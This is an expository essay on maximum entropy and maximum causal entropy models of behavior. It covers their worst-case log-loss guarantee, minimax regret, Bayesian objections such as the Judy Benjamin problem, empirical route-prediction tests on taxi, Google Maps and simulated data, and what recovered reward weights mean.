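Even a cautious forecaster might object to how the theorem measures harm. Her expected loss includes the driver's own entropy, which no forecaster can avoid. She may prefer to minimize only the rest, D(P‖q). This divergence is her *regret*, the expected loss beyond that of the best forecast for that driver.

The maximum entropy forecast's regret is largest against the most predictable driver in Γ, (0.25, 0, 0.75), where it is 0.339 nats. Against (0, 0.5, 0.5) it is only 0.208. Moving a little probability from the middle route to the other two gives the forecast (0.137, 0.227, 0.637), which has a regret of 0.274 at both ends of the segment. Regret is convex in the driver's probabilities, so it is lower everywhere in between. No other forecast has a smaller worst-case regret.

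| True behavior | Loss of maximum entropy forecast | Loss of minimax-regret forecast | Regret of maximum entropy forecast | Regret of minimax-regret forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.901 | 0.967 | 0.208 | 0.274 |
| (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0 | 0.005 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| (0.25, 0, 0.75) | 0.901 | 0.837 | 0.339 | 0.274 |

The two forecasts are close here, but no weight per bakery can produce the minimax-regret forecast, because its losses on the three routes are not evenly spaced. Someone who minimizes worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss therefore gives up the exponential form, and with it the fitted reward.

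The *redundancy-capacity theorem* of information theory describes the minimax-regret forecast. Haussler proved a general version in 1997, which Grünwald and Dawid derive again as a special case of their own results. It states that

min over q, max over P, of D(P‖q) = max over priors of I(driver; action).

A prior here assigns a probability to each possible driver. I is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning the driver's identity would reduce uncertainty about the action. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) derives the result in three steps. First, the worst regret over drivers equals the worst average regret over priors, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Second, a minimax theorem lets us treat the forecaster as choosing her forecast after the prior is fixed. Third, her best forecast is then the average of the drivers' action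 probabilities, weighted by the prior, and her remaining average regret is the mutual information.

In the bakery example, the worst prior gives probability 0.454 to the driver who splits evenly and 0.546 to the one who never takes the middle route. Mixing their habits in these proportions gives route probabilities of (0.137, 0.227, 0.637), and the mutual information between driver and route is 0.274 nats. Maximum entropy selects the mixture with the most total uncertainty, while minimax regret counts only the uncertainty that knowing the driver would remove.

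For sequences of actions, the regret of the maximum causal entropy forecast can differ more from one agent to another. In the stay-or-go game, the regret is 0.054 nats against the agent who goes least often and 0.538 nats against the one who always goes, if both agents choose evenly in X.

Grünwald and Dawid remark that regret is a more natural standard than total loss in many statistical problems. A gambler might object that her total loss is what bankrupts her, even if her regret is small. I don't see how the mathematics can settle this for a single trip, but the case for regret gets much stronger when the forecaster can learn.

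Suppose she predicts 100 trips by one driver with fixed habits, and sees the result of each before forecasting the next. The forecast with the smallest worst-case total loss is still (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) for every trip, whatever the driver has done so far. This is because the driver might have exactly those probabilities, and any other forecast would then increase her expected loss. If the driver never takes the middle route, her regret after 100 trips is 34 nats.

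A forecaster who minimizes worst-case regret does learn. As *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) explains, her forecast is a Bayesian mixture over the possible drivers, which she updates after each trip. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) cites a 1990 result by Clarke and Barron that the total regret of such a mixture grows like (d/2) log T, for d unknown parameters and T predictions. The bakery segment has one unknown parameter, so the large-sample formula gives a worst-case regret of roughly 2 nats over 100 trips. Most people would accept a worst-case total loss about 2 nats higher, on a base of 90, for the chance to save more than 30 nats against the most predictable driver.

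A defender of maximum entropy can answer that the modeler doesn't have to keep the same forecast for 100 days and can refit it with more features as records accumulate. That is good advice, but it doesn't follow from the worst-case loss standard.

### A conflict with Bayesian updating

Before she knows anything about the driver, maximum entropy gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. Once she learns the average, the probabilities become proportional to 1, r and r² for some positive r. The middle route's probability is then r/(1 + r + r²), which stays at one third if the average is exactly one bakery (r = 1) and is lower for any other average. At an average of 0.5 or 1.5, it is 0.268.

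A Bayesian cannot plan to change her mind like this. Her probability today must equal the expected value of her probability tomorrow. If nearly every possible discovery would lower the probability of the middle route, that probability should already be lower. The two forecasts are consistent only if she was certain all along that the average would be exactly 1. Friedman and Shimony raised this objection against Jaynes in 1971.

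The inconsistency can cost her money. Suppose she treats her forecasts as fair prices and today spends 33.3 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the driver takes the middle route. Tomorrow she learns that the average is 1.5 and sells the ticket for 26.8 cents. She would have lost the same amount if the average were 0.5. She would have broken even if it were exactly 1, and no average would have given her a profit.

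*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) gives a better-known example that starts from a reference forecast. Private Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. She gives probability 1/2 to being in friendly Blue territory and 1/4 to each of two Red areas, the headquarters area and the second company area. An officer radios that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in the headquarters area is 3/4. The new probabilities with the smallest divergence from her old ones are 0.351 for Red headquarters, 0.117 for the other Red area and 0.532 for Blue. She is now more confident that she is in Blue territory, even though the officer said he didn't know whether she had strayed into Red. If he had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the Blue probability would be about 0.58.

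Van Fraassen's closing note reports a reply from Williams, who had defended the principle. As the officer's figure approaches 1, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3. A figure of 1 would rule out the second Red area, and ordinary Bayesian conditioning on that also gives 2/3. So for the probability to change continuously, it must rise somewhere between the two cases.

This removes some of the strangeness but doesn't solve the planning problem. A figure below 1/2 would also raise the Blue probability, so Judy could predict before the report that she would probably feel safer after it. A Bayesian would also consider why the officer chose to report this figure, which the constraint leaves out. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon, 2019) discusses Vasudevan's reading of the rule as a kind of charity, in which Judy assumes that the report omits nothing relevant.

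Philosophers still disagree about her case. Douven and Romeijn's *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) solves it with a different updating rule, which leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2. Lukits's *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports maximum entropy.

This causes trouble for someone who forecasts drivers only if she also uses the forecasts as beliefs, for instance by trading tickets at those prices on different days. The worst-case theorem does not require the forecast to express what she believes. Before she learns the average, the uniform forecast guarantees a loss of at most 1.099 nats. Afterwards, the new forecast guarantees a loss of at most 0.901 nats, and both guarantees are correct.

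### Where the constraints come from

The theorem takes Γ as given, but modelers start with records of trips. Uffink (1996) points out in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that they need a further rule to turn data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value of each feature equal to its sample average. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and observes that other rules lead to very different probabilities. Whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning also depends crucially on the rule chosen.

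A tolerance can handle sampling error, but using only the average also discards the rest of the record. Suppose that in 100 recorded trips the driver took the middle route 50 times, the third route 50 times and the first route never. The average is 1.5, so the maximum entropy forecast gives the first route a probability of 11.6%. If that probability were right, the chance of not seeing the first route once in 100 independent trips would be about four in a million.

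A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over all possible habits would use the counts to forecast (0.01, 0.495, 0.495). If the driver splits evenly between the last two routes, this forecast loses 0.703 nats per trip instead of 0.901. The theorem still holds, but it protects the forecaster against drivers whom her own records have almost ruled out.

The objection has less force when averages are all anyone can observe. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) gives the example of a gas, whose temperature a physicist can measure without tracking individual molecules. A GPS trace is more like a record of every molecule. A modeler who reduces it to 22 feature totals is choosing to discard detail, usually to get a model that works for many destinations, and needs to defend that choice on other grounds.

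### The objective Bayesian defense

Some philosophers think that maximum entropy tells people what to believe. Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, defend three norms: degrees of belief should be probabilities, should fit the evidence about physical chances, and should otherwise be no more extreme than the evidence demands. Philosophers had usually justified these norms separately, but Landes and Williamson derive all three from the single aim of minimizing worst-case expected loss.

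They assume that people forming a belief normally have no realistic idea what losses it will expose them to, and so need a default loss function. They propose four conditions for this default, which only log loss meets: fully believing a truth incurs no loss, the loss grows as belief in the truth falls, the loss from a proposition depends only on the degree of belief in that proposition, and losses on unrelated propositions add up.

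The rest of the argument is less clear-cut than the theorem for forecasts. To show that beliefs should be probabilities, Landes and Williamson have to score beliefs in every proposition, including "the driver took the first or the second route". The safest beliefs then maximize a generalized entropy, which depends on the weight given to each way of dividing up the possibilities. Ordinary entropy gives all the weight to the finest division, so it fails their requirement that every proposition count. It is still a limiting case of the entropies that meet the requirement, and Landes and Williamson conclude that its maximizer is one of several rational choices.

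They prefer ordinary entropy to its rivals because its probabilities stay the same when someone adds an irrelevant yes-or-no question to the language, such as whether it is raining. In an example with four possibilities, adding such a question changes the probability of the first from 0.533 to 0.530 under one of the rival entropies, but that probability does not change under ordinary entropy.

This invariance holds for rain because rain splits every route into the same number of cases. But if the middle route has two lanes and the modeler counts each lane as a separate action, maximum entropy gives that route a probability of 0.375 instead of 0.268. Grünwald argues that the game-theoretic reading avoids many such problems. A forecaster who must also predict the lane is playing a different game, which explains why her safest forecast is different. If nobody cares about the lane, she should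 leave it out. Someone who wants a good forecast can accept this answer, but it is harder to accept for someone who wants to know how strongly to believe that the driver took the middle route.

Landes and Williamson give conditioning a smaller role in updating than other Bayesians do. Citing Seidenfeld, they note that conditioning and maximizing entropy again agree when the new evidence only establishes that some proposition is true and the conditioned probabilities still satisfy the old constraints. In the bakery example, the conditioned probabilities can violate the old constraint. If the forecaster learns that the driver avoided the first route today, conditioning gives (0, 0.303, 0.697), with an average of 1.697. Maximizing entropy again with the average held at 1.5 gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). Conditioning is surely right here, since the 1.5 described trips in general and not the ones on which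 the driver avoids the first route.

Their defense explains why a worst-case reasoner would use log loss and end up near maximum entropy. It offers little to someone who doubts worst-case reasoning, because it assumes that rational people should aim to avoid the worst case.

### With and without the worst-case standard

Someone who accepts the worst-case standard, trusts Γ and cares about total log loss rather than regret has sufficient reason to use the maximum entropy forecast, because no other forecast does as well by that standard. She doesn't need a theory of how drivers make decisions. But this argument alone doesn't give her a reason to believe that the driver takes the first route on 11.6% of trips, even though it justifies using 11.6% as her forecast.

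Someone who rejects the worst-case standard can still use the mathematics. She knows in advance that the expected loss is 0.901 nats per trip for every driver in Γ. She also knows that perfect knowledge of the driver's habits could reduce this loss by at most 0.339 nats per trip, which helps her decide whether to collect more data. Neither fact is a reason to prefer this forecast to one based on her own knowledge of drivers. She would have to compare how well the two predict real trips.

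## How well do these models forecast real behavior?

The theorem bounds the expected loss, but the bound may be high, and another model may better predict the people being studied. Only tests on recorded behavior can settle these questions. Researchers have run such tests on taxi drivers, survey respondents, Google Maps users and people playing driving games. They have also tested the models on simulated agents, but those results are weaker evidence about people.

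### Taxi drivers and time diaries

The best-known early test used the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues reviewed the results from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. For each trip, they compared a model's most likely route to the destination with the route the driver took. In the table, "shared distance" is the average overlap between the two routes, and a "close match" is a trip with at least 90% overlap.

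| Model | Shared distance | Close matches | Log loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Turn-by-turn | 77.3% | 50.4% | 7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | 6.85 |

The maximum margin method searches for weights that score the demonstrated routes above every alternative by a clear margin. The turn-by-turn model rates each turn by the best route that begins with it, then gives better turns exponentially higher probability. The maximum entropy model instead takes into account every route that begins with the turn.

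A variant of the turn-by-turn model narrowed the gap slightly, with 77.7% of the distance shared and 50.8% of routes closely matched. The maximum entropy model's advantage is clearer in log loss. If the logarithms are natural, it typically gave the driver's actual route a probability of about 1 in 940, against 1 in 2,700 for the turn-by-turn model. Rawat and Rust describe the maximum entropy model as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the share of distance that the predicted and real routes had in common, and only 53% of the predicted routes closely matched the real ones.

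Adding the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion raised the shared distance to 82.6% and close matches to 61.0%. Ziebart and colleagues compared this version with Markov models, which predict the next turn from how often drivers going to roughly the same place took each turn in the past. The routes these models predicted shared about 62% of their distance with the real ones, ten points less than the fastest route did. Dividing the destinations more finely, from one cell to a 30-by-30 grid, made the predictions slightly worse. A finer grid leaves fewer past trips for each destination, whereas the maximum entropy model learns the same weights from all trips.

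The same paper reports a less favorable result on the daily activities of 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. The researchers fitted models to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Assigning equal probability to each of the 18 activity types gave a log loss of 1,200.9 bits per day of 288 five-minute steps. A Markov model reduced this to 122.6 bits, and the maximum entropy model to 118.3.

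Nearly all of the improvement came from knowing that people usually keep doing what they were doing five minutes ago. The maximum entropy model also used the time of day and facts such as age and gender, so some of its 4.3-bit advantage may come from better information rather than a better method. The researchers called these experiments preliminary.

### Simulated pursuers, mechanics and players

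Both forecasting tests in the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues used simulated agents. In one, three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each gained or lost utility when it shared a square with another. Attempted moves succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. In some of the resulting behavior, one fugitive helped its pursuer corner a second, more desirable fugitive so that it would be spared.

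The comparison covered six settings, each with five sequences for training and one for testing, all 40 time steps long. The paper calls its measure perplexity, but the formula is the average log probability per action. The maximum causal entropy model consistently beat a trajectory-level model, which in effect assumes that agents can choose lucky outcomes at a penalty. This assumption is especially bad when moves can fail 80% of the time.

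At each step, the simulated agents drew a planning horizon at random and took the best action for that horizon, rather than following the winning model's formula. The result therefore shows some robustness to a different kind of agent, though the comparison was with a model already known to mishandle chance.

The other test used a simulated mechanic and a car that would not start. At each step the mechanic tested or repaired a part, and each action had three features: its cost to the owner, its profit for the mechanic and the time it took. The baseline was a Markov model that predicted actions in proportion to their past frequency. The maximum causal entropy model consistently outperformed it, even with a tenth of the training data, and its error rate soon reached the limit set by the randomness in the mechanic's choices.

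This test was kinder to the model. The researchers generated the mechanic's choices by adding bell-curve noise to the value of each action and picking the highest total. Noise with a slightly different distribution would have produced choice probabilities of the model's own exponential form. The model also had exactly the three features that the mechanic cared about, a luxury nobody has with real mechanics. (The paper's remaining experiment, with a simulated helicopter, measured how well a controller flew rather than how well a model forecast.)

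The closest thing to a test of the worst case is in the 2011 paper by Ziebart and colleagues on games with several players. Instead of feature averages, the forecaster knows only that the players are in a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning that they may coordinate on a plan but none can gain by deviating from it. Traffic lights are an example, since a driver facing a red light has good reason to stop if the cross traffic has a green one. A game can have many correlated equilibria, and the maximum causal entropy forecast minimizes the worst-case log loss over all of them.

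The researchers generated 100 random games with three players and 100 with four. For each game, they computed the maximum causal entropy equilibrium and six others, such as the one with the highest total payoff and the one worst for a particular player. They then used each equilibrium to forecast the players' first joint action under each of the others.

| Forecast | Three players: average log loss | Three players: share given zero probability | Four players: average log loss | Four players: share given zero probability |
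|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | 1.97 bits | 0% | 3.48 bits | 0% |
| Six other equilibria | 2.52 to 2.83 bits | 0% to 14.7% | 4.18 to 5.93 bits | 0% to 17.6% |

A rival's log loss would have been infinite if it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred, so the researchers left those cases out of the averages. They also capped the penalty for very small probabilities. Even with these adjustments in their favor, all six rivals did worse in the four-player games than guessing evenly among the 16 joint actions, which has a loss of 4 bits.

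With three players, the maximum causal entropy forecast's loss stayed between 1.95 and 2.01 bits whichever equilibrium the players followed. A forecast that favored player 1 over player 2 did better when the players followed the equilibrium that was best for player 1, with a loss of 1.90 bits compared with 1.95 for maximum causal entropy.

These results match the theorem's predictions, but the alternatives tested were weak. Each was a single, rather extreme equilibrium that nobody had designed as a forecast, and some ruled out actions that were possible. An average of the six would have been a fairer comparison.

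### Larger road networks

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used far more human data than the taxi study and richer rewards. It compares several methods on driving routes in a group of metropolitan areas, counting a prediction as accurate only if it matches the whole route. The fastest route matched exactly on 40.3% of trips, or 42.7% with hand-set penalties. The table shows results for the maximum entropy model with four kinds of reward.

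| Reward | Log loss | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.44 | 45.2% |
| Sparse linear | 26.75 | 49.2% |
| Neural network | 3.73 | 45.4% |
| Neural network plus sparse linear | 2.89 | 50.1% |

Changing the reward from linear to sparse linear, a much more flexible form, raised the accuracy by four points but multiplied the log loss by six. Presumably the model ranked the right route first more often, but gave almost no probability to some of the other routes that drivers took. That might be acceptable in a navigation app that displays one route, but it would ruin a gambler who bet according to the model's probabilities. The turn-by-turn model's log loss also jumped to almost 27 with this reward, so the problem comes from the reward, not from maximizing entropy.

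The choice between these two methods mattered much less than the choice of reward. With the same reward, their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Neither method consistently had the lower log loss. With a linear reward, the turn-by-turn model had a loss of 3.93 and the maximum entropy model 4.44, the reverse of the Pittsburgh result. With the richest reward, the maximum entropy model had a slightly lower loss for cars (2.89 against 2.97) and a higher loss for two-wheelers (2.92 against 2.69).

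The Google trips come from people who were using the app's navigation. Many were probably following a suggested route, so a model could score well partly by learning which routes the app tends to suggest. For this reason, Tran and colleagues warn that the routes may not reveal the preferences of drivers in general.

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) compares route-choice models on taxi trips in Shanghai, using between 100 and 10,000 trips for training. One of its baselines is *recursive logit*, a route-choice model from economics. On a road map where each turn has a predictable result, recursive logit uses the same soft values and gives the same probabilities as maximum causal entropy. Comparing the two on the same features would therefore only test different ways of fitting the weights.

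The Shanghai researchers dropped all trips shorter than 15 road segments, which left 24,470. About 80% of the dropped trips followed the shortest path, and the models hardly differed on them. Excluding them was sensible, but it shows how much an average score depends on the mix of trips, since any reasonable model would look good on a test set full of short ones.

Log loss also could not be computed for models that choose from a list of candidate routes, because the driver's real route might not be on the list, which here held only the five shortest paths. A soft-value model avoids this problem because it gives every route to the destination some probability.

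### Against models that simply copy actions

*Behavior cloning* predicts the next action directly from the current situation, with no reward or planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with reward-based models on two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a street on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. Each task offered five actions at every step. The researchers tested the models on street layouts and traffic scenarios held out of training.

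Kim and colleagues' "standard" reward-based model uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward by training the model against a classifier trained to distinguish its behavior from the participants'. Like maximum causal entropy, it assumes soft-optimal choices, but it only approximates them with neural networks. They also built a version that combines several policies with different planning horizons, in proportions that depend on the situation.

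The "outcome gap" in the table is the average difference between the model's success rate and the participant's when the model plays whole episodes by itself. I have added the log loss of assigning equal probability to each of the five actions.

| Model | Crossing: log loss | Crossing: outcome gap | Highway: log loss | Highway: outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.62 | 0.141 |
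| Time-to-collision rule | 1.17 | 0.514 | 0.67 | 0.146 |
| Standard adversarial | 15.67 | 0.280 | 4.42 | 0.123 |
| Variable planning horizon | 1.58 | 0.178 | 1.51 | 0.119 |
| Guessing evenly | 1.61 | – | 1.61 | – |

Behavior cloning clearly had the lowest log loss on both tasks. The standard adversarial model did far worse than giving every action equal probability, although the action it rated most likely was correct 55% of the time on the street and 63% on the highway. The improved version barely beat equal probabilities. A simple rule based on the time before a collision did much better than either version.

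The theorem's model could not have produced these numbers under the theorem's assumptions, bad as they look for entropy-based forecasting. Its expected loss would equal its causal entropy, which with five actions is at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats per action. So a loss of 15.67 means that the adversarial training produced a different policy from the theorem's, one that must have given some common actions almost no probability.

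Limiting the model to a fixed planning horizon of five steps, along with using a simpler reward network, cut the loss on the street task from 15.67 to 2.11. Letting the horizon vary cut it further to 1.58. But the researchers fitted the proportions of the different horizons directly to the participants' actions, so part of that last improvement comes from the same kind of training as behavior cloning. Short horizons also did well in the Google Maps study, where the best model planned softly for a limited number of steps and then followed the single best route. It had a log loss of 2.88 and matched 50.3% of routes exactly.

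The reward-based models matched outcomes better. The variable-horizon model came closest to the participants' success rates on both tasks, but on the street its advantage over behavior cloning was small, and the two models' results overlapped across repeated training runs. On the highway, even the standard adversarial model came closer to the participants' success rate than behavior cloning did.

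The two measures can disagree because log loss tests each prediction in a situation that a person reached. When a model plays by itself, one odd move can lead to a situation that no participant reached. Behavior cloning has no examples to copy there, and its mistakes can then build up, while a model with a reward can still use the reward to choose a move.

It is less clear how these models compare with large sequence models, which can use a person's whole history. The review by Tran and colleagues, which covers searches up to August 2026, lists a dozen representative transport studies. As the review describes them, none directly compares a large sequence model with maximum causal entropy on the same trips. The closest is a 2026 study of prompted language models, which predicted travel mode and trip purpose competitively when labeled examples were scarce, but their advantage shrank as other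 models received more data.

### What a held-out score measures

Most of these tests fit a model to some of the records and measure its average loss on the rest. Tran and colleagues point out that this score estimates performance only for the population, network and actions in the evaluation. They found much less evidence about responses to real interventions, such as a new toll, or about applying a model fitted on one network to another.

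Average accuracy on similar data does not test the worst-case guarantee. If all the drivers in a test set share the same habits, a forecast fitted to those habits can beat maximum entropy however many trips the test includes. To test the guarantee, we would need people with the same feature averages but different habits. The game experiment did something similar by changing which equilibrium the players followed.

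Holding out whole people is a step in that direction. Morales and Ferreri drew 900 moments from their recordings of ten pairs of drivers and refitted the model ten times, leaving out one pair each time. The maneuver the driver chose had an average rank of 0.898 among the candidates, where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance. The averages for individual pairs ranged from 0.848 to 0.934, so the model did well above chance for every pair. But chance is a weak baseline. The average log loss was 3.36 nats, the same as guessing evenly among about 29 maneuvers, which is impressive only if the planner had many more than that to choose from.

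A modeler can also check the theorem's assumptions directly by comparing the fitted model's causal entropy with its average log loss on new records. If the averages and dynamics still hold, the two should agree apart from sampling error. A large gap means that the averages or dynamics have changed or that the fitting went wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the features were well chosen, since a model with no features passes the test by giving every action equal probability. Nor does a low loss show that people choose in the way the model describes.

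### Few records, new destinations

The case for a reward-based model is strongest when the forecaster has few records of the exact situation she needs to predict. In the car test, replacing a table of frequencies with three weights reduced the data needed by at least nine tenths. In Pittsburgh, drivers' trips to one part of the city helped predict their trips to another. Tran and colleagues report that the Shanghai model also made predictions for destinations left out of its training. Each model needs the right map, and its weights have to stay the same when the destination changes.

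Maximum entropy models lose their advantage over flexible models when there are many records from familiar situations. If the features leave out something about a driver's habits, the maximum entropy forecast will still leave it out after another million trips, unless the modeler adds a feature. A flexible model can learn the actual frequencies, so its excess loss shrinks toward zero as records accumulate.

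The better choice also depends on what the forecast is for. For predicting a driver's next move on a busy, well-recorded road, the results of Kim and colleagues favor behavior cloning. A planner who wants to simulate complete trips to a hospital that hasn't opened yet has more reason to use a reward, because there are no trips to copy.

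## What does the recovered reward mean inside the prediction argument?

A planner who uses the fitted weights to simulate trips to a hospital that hasn't opened yet assumes that they describe something lasting about drivers. The worst-case theorem is a reason to fit those weights, but whether it also supports that assumption depends on what the weights represent in the proof.

### A game without preferences

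The forecasting game represents the driver only as the distribution P that Nature picks, and P only has to have the required feature averages. P could describe someone who loves bakeries, someone who has never noticed one, or a car that turns at random at every junction. The proof doesn't use any facts about what the driver wants, so the guarantee holds in all three cases.

The weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints, and a multiplier measures how fast the best achievable result changes as its constraint moves. In the example with three routes to work, let G(τ) be the guaranteed loss when the driver passes τ bakeries per trip on average:

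G(τ) = log Z(θ) − θτ.

Now raise τ slightly. The last term lowers the loss by θ times the increase. The fitted θ shifts too, but this has no first-order effect, because the fitted θ is the one that minimizes log Z − θτ. Therefore

dG/dτ = −θ.

At an average of 1.5 bakeries, the weight θ is 0.834, so raising the average by 0.01 lowers the forecaster's guaranteed loss by about 0.0083 nats. The weight is the rate, in nats per bakery, at which her loss falls as the average rises. A higher average helps her here because it leaves the driver less room to vary, until at exactly two bakeries only one route is possible. At an average of one bakery the weight is zero, and at 0.5 it is −0.834. It is therefore positive when the driver passes more bakeries on average than someone who picks evenly among the three routes, and negative when the driver passes fewer. The same derivation works for sequences.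 In the stay-or-go game θ is ln 7, so raising the feature average by 0.01 lowers the guaranteed loss by about 0.019 nats.

The weight per bakery also depends on what the forecaster has to predict. Suppose the route with two bakeries has two lanes, and she must now forecast the lane as well. The probabilities of the four actions are proportional to 1, r, r² and r², and an average of 1.5 requires r = 1.5. The weight drops from 0.834 to 0.405, although the driver and the average are the same. This makes sense in the game, because a higher average now pushes the driver toward a route where the lane is also uncertain.

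The same reasoning applies outside behavior. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* explains that every parameter of an exponential family is the multiplier for a constraint on one average. For a gas with a known average energy, that multiplier is an inverse temperature (up to sign), which doesn't mean that the molecules prefer lower energy.

*Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a draft textbook chapter, describes the fit as a different game, in which one player proposes behavior and the other sets the weights to tell it apart from the demonstrations. If the proposed behavior passes too few bakeries, the second player raises θ. Once the averages match, no choice of weights can tell the proposed behavior from the demonstrations. Here too, the weights are set by someone comparing behaviors, not by the driver.

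In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues drew their models as influence diagrams, which decision analysts use to find the choice with the highest expected utility. They cautioned that in their version "utilities should be interpreted as potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". A potential is a function that makes some outcomes more probable than others. But when they discussed games with several players in the same paper, they recommended such models for "uncovering the motives of negotiating parties", which treats utilities as much more than potentials.

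### The same formulas from a driver with tastes

Economists reach the same formulas from a theory about how the driver chooses. Rawat and Rust recount that in 1987 Rust extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of single choices to sequences of choices. Each morning the driver has a separate whim for each route, a number that adds to the route's ordinary reward. He knows all his whims and takes the route with the highest total. The observer sees only which route he took.

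If the whims are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, the probability of taking route x is

exp(R(x)/σ) / Σ_y exp(R(y)/σ),

where R is the ordinary reward. With σ = 1 and R = θ·f, this is the maximum entropy formula. In this theory θ really does describe preferences. A bakery is worth 0.834 to the driver, on a scale where each whim has a standard deviation of 1.28. If only two routes are open and one has an extra bakery, he takes that one 70% of the time.

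Each quantity in the example then has two meanings:

| Quantity | In the forecasting game | In the theory of whims |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.834 | Fall in guaranteed loss per extra bakery in the average | Value of a bakery to the driver |
| −log p\* = 2.152 for the first route | Forecaster's loss when the driver takes it | Average whim for that route on days he takes it |
| log Z = 2.152 | Constant term in the loss formula | Driver's expected total from the day's best route |
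| Entropy = 0.901 | Guaranteed expected loss | Average whim for the route he takes |

The second and third rows agree because the first route has no bakeries. In one column, the entropy is what the forecaster doesn't know, and in the other it is a benefit that only the driver can see. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025), a study of rail commuters around Tokyo, makes the same comparison. Its fitted coefficients can be interpreted as the ones that best explain individual choices or as the multipliers that enforce an average cost, and the algebra is the same for both.

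The game derivation covers every driver in the matching set, while the theory of whims, with bakeries as the only feature, describes only the driver with probabilities (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). The theory also requires the whims to be fresh at each step, so it excludes a driver who craves pastry all week. Rawat and Rust call these assumptions restrictive and say economists adopt them largely to make the computation manageable. In the version with two lanes, the theory assumes a separate whim for each lane, which few drivers would recognize as true of themselves.

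In return, the theory supports predictions that the game does not, such as the 70% figure for a day when one route is closed. The theory is also easier to refute, because a driver with the tastes it describes would have only a 0.2% chance of avoiding the middle route on 20 trips in a row. The worst-case guarantee would still hold after such a record, as long as the true average was still 1.5.

People who agree that the formula describes the driver can still disagree about what he wants. Economists treat each choice as the best one for him that day. Gleave and Toyer say the entropy bonus models suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason for people to care about the entropy of their own behavior, but they mention a third account, in which choices are random because gathering information about the options takes effort.

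The difference matters if someone offers the driver an autopilot that always takes the route with two bakeries, which gives him a reward of 1.67. If his other choices were mistakes, he has been getting 1.25 on average, so the autopilot leaves him 0.42 better off. If they followed his whims, he has been getting 2.15, so the autopilot leaves him 0.48 worse off, even though θ and the forecast are the same in both cases.

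### A route the driver never takes

The driver with probabilities (0.25, 0, 0.75) takes the first route one day in four and never takes the middle one. On any ordinary reading, he prefers the first route to the middle one. But the recovered reward is higher for the middle route (0.834) than for the first (0).

The fit is sound as a forecast, and its expected loss is the guaranteed 0.901 nats. The forecaster knew only the average, and another driver with the same average might use the middle route half the time. But if roadworks close the third route and a navigation app uses the weights to suggest a replacement, it will send this driver down the one road he avoids.

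The fit reverses the order of the first two routes for him and for every other driver who takes the first route on more than one trip in six. These drivers cover a third of the segment. More records of the same kind will not correct the ranking, because they only confirm that the average is 1.5.

### Adding the missing feature

One could reply that the modeler left out a feature. Perhaps the middle route has a level crossing that the driver hates. Adding a feature for that route corrects the ranking and lowers the guaranteed loss to the driver's own entropy, 0.562 nats.

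The added feature makes the weights harder to read as a description of what the driver values. He never takes the middle route, so an exact fit would give it a weight of minus infinity, and the modeler has to allow some tolerance. The weight is −3.05 if the forecast may give that route a probability of up to 0.02, and −3.75 if the limit is 0.01. The strength of the driver's apparent dislike of the crossing therefore depends on a setting the modeler chose. The weight per bakery, the original feature, also falls from 0.834 to about 0.56, so its meaning changes too.

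The modeler has also used two weights to describe three routes, which is enough to match exactly how often the driver takes each one. The difference in reward between two routes is then just the logarithm of the ratio of how often he takes them. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward of log π(a|s) fits any observed behavior perfectly. A weight for "the middle route" doesn't help predict how often he would take a fourth route. A weight for level crossings would help, but the records fit equally well if he is avoiding a school or a speed bump on the same road. To choose among these explanations, the modeler must already know something about the driver.

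Forecasting accuracy also doesn't reliably show which features are missing. Suppose the driver is terrified of a certain bridge, but nearly all the recorded trips stay on one side of the river. Adding a feature for the bridge would barely change the log loss, even though his fear could be the most important fact in deciding which new job he should take.

### What matching the averages does guarantee

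Feature matching does guarantee something about value, as Abbeel and Ng showed for copying an expert. If the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·f, any policy with the same feature averages gets the same average reward as the driver, whatever θ is. In the abstract of his thesis, Ziebart distinguishes this performance guarantee from a predictive one: being as uncertain as possible beyond matching the averages minimizes the worst-case log loss. Among the policies that match the averages, only the maximum causal entropy policy has the predictive guarantee.

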